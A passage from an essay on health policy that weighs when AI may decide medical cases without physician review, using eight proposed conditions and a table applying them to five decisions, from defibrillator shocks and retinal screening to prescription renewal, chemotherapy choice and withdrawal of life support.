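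Taken literally, that would allow a sufficiently good AI to act alone. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's summer policies. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that they call for regulations making any use of AI in health care physician-led. The two are compatible only if "physician-led" can mean that physicians set the limits and audit the results without seeing each case first.

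Patients need independent evidence as much as doctors do, so the two organizations' demand for it is reasonable even though both represent people whose income and authority are at stake. Neither organization has shown, however, that physicians make fewer mistakes than an AI would.

### Eight conditions

The positions of the FDA, the licensing proposals and the medical organizations overlap more than one would expect from the public debate. Together with research on how AI fails, they support eight conditions for letting an AI decide a case alone. No regulator or medical body has adopted this list, and choosing the conditions involves judgement.

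1. The task has clear limits. "Renew these 40 drugs for adults who are not pregnant" is a task that somebody can test. "Look after this patient" is not.
2. Somebody can check the outcomes, including those of people whom the AI sent home or refused to treat.
3. The harm from a mistake is reversible, or slow enough for someone to notice and step in. The exception is when there is no time to wait for a human.
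4. The AI reliably escalates cases it can't handle, and its testers have looked for cases in which it is confident and wrong.
5. The evidence comes from patients, equipment and clinics like those where the AI will work, and is large enough to say something about rare harm.
6. Someone who doesn't profit from the AI monitors its results and can switch it off, with a plan for the patients who relied on it.
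7. A named party has accepted liability and can afford to pay.
8. A patient can have a human decide instead, before the AI's decision takes effect.

Meeting one condition well doesn't always make up for failing another. A generous insurance policy doesn't make a dangerous AI safe, and an AI can't escalate cases reliably if nobody has defined which ones it should handle. But if mistakes are mild and show up the next day, a regulator can reasonably accept less evidence in advance.

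The exception in the third condition depends on where the patient is. Leaving aside questions of consent and liability, an AI should act without waiting if:

*harm from the AI's mistakes < harm from the clinician's mistakes + harm from waiting*

Whether an AI should decide alone to give the clot-dissolving drug for stroke can depend on how far away the specialist is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI's mistakes would seriously harm 30 of every 1,000 patients and a specialist's would harm 20. If the specialist is five minutes away and the delay harms another 4, waiting is better, because it harms 24 in total rather than 30. If the specialist is 40 minutes away and the delay harms another 32, letting the AI decide is better, because waiting would harm 52. A regulator that wrote one rule for this drug everywhere would therefore be wrong in one of the two places.

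### Five decisions

The table applies the conditions to five decisions, four of which can be life-critical. The ratings and verdicts are judgements based on the available evidence, not an official classification.

| Condition | Defibrillator shock (AED) | Retinal screening | Prescription renewal | Chemotherapy choice | Withdrawal of life support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Yes | Yes | Yes, for listed drugs | No, it depends on the patient's goals | No |
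| Outcomes can be checked | Yes, from the recorded trace | Yes, by regrading photographs | Partly, since some harm shows only in blood tests | Partly, and only after months | Hardly ever |
| Reversible or slow harm, or no time for a human | No time | Usually slow | Depends on the drug | No | No |
| Reliable escalation | Little need, if an ambulance is coming | Yes for unreadable photographs | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
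| Evidence in the population served | Yes | In some populations | Not yet | No | No |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Partly | Yes, if someone regrades a sample | Yes, in Utah's pilots | Not set up | Not set up |
| Named liable party | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer, for at least one product | Partly | Not settled | Not settled |
| Human on request | Impossible in time | If the clinic arranges it | Yes, in Utah | Yes, normally | The patient usually can't ask |
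| Verdict | Allow | Allow, with checks | Some drugs, after better evidence | Don't allow | Don't allow |

The AED fails the last condition, the right to a human decision, but that is no reason to forbid it. That right is meant to protect patients, and patients in cardiac arrest would die waiting for a clinician to decide.

Retinal screening comes close to meeting every condition if the clinic has evidence from people like its own patients. The clinic also needs a rule, separate from the software, that anyone with new blurred vision should see a specialist whatever the AI reports, because the AI is meant to screen people without symptoms.

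Whether an AI may renew a prescription alone should depend on the drug. It could reasonably be allowed to renew allergy tablets first, since a mistake will usually be mild and easy to correct. Permission to renew blood thinners should come later, and should require a recent kidney test result on file and much more evidence than a few hundred error-free renewals.

The choice of chemotherapy doesn't meet the conditions for an AI to decide alone, mainly because the right choice depends on what the patient wants and there is normally time for her to talk to an oncologist. Some of the harm is reversible, since she can stop after the first cycle if it makes her too ill. But a patient who should have had the stronger treatment can't get back the months in which her cancer grew.

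Withdrawing life support fails for a deeper reason, which is that acting on the AI's prediction makes the prediction hard to check. Suppose an AI rates 100 unconscious patients as having no chance of recovery, and the hospital withdraws treatment from all of them. All 100 die, so the AI's record looks perfect even if ten would have woken up with continued treatment. The hospital could learn the truth only from patients whose families insisted on continuing, who may differ from the rest. Doctors' predictions have the same flaw, so an AI's estimate might help correct a doctor who gives up too early. But machines are keeping these patients alive, so people usually have hours or days to decide. Better accuracy also would not settle who has the right to end a patient's treatment, or whether the patient would have wanted it to end.

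### Where each side would object

Supporters of autonomy would say that the verdict on renewals is too strict, because hurried doctors don't have to meet eight conditions before they approve refills. While regulators wait for better evidence, some patients will run out of pills. It is fair to object that the AI is held to a stricter standard than doctors, but that doesn't justify skipping a trial. The best response is to compare the AI with real refill clinics in a trial, and to accept it for the drugs where patients do at least as well.

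They might also object to the verdict on chemotherapy. Emanuel and Khosla count prescribing treatment in line with guidelines among five tasks at which they say AI already rivals doctors. An AI could explain the treatments in the guidelines, and the patient could choose one herself. If a trial showed that patients who did this understood their options and lived as well and as long as those who saw an oncologist, the verdict ought to change. Withdrawing life support is different, and it is not one of those five tasks.

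Medical organizations and consumer advocates would object from the other direction. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) argues that treating renewal as a low-risk administrative task is unsafe. It also warns that pilots that review only an initial batch of cases make human review occasional rather than continuous. This warning is sound when review shrinks on a schedule, but it has less force when review shrinks only after the AI has met a demanding standard and returns if the AI later falls below it.

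The AMA might accept AI retinal screening more readily than even the simplest AI prescription renewal. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that he doesn't think simply performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. But an eye-screening AI also decides which patients go home without seeing a specialist. If the AMA doesn't consider that decision practising medicine, it needs to explain why renewing a prescription for an allergy tablet would be.
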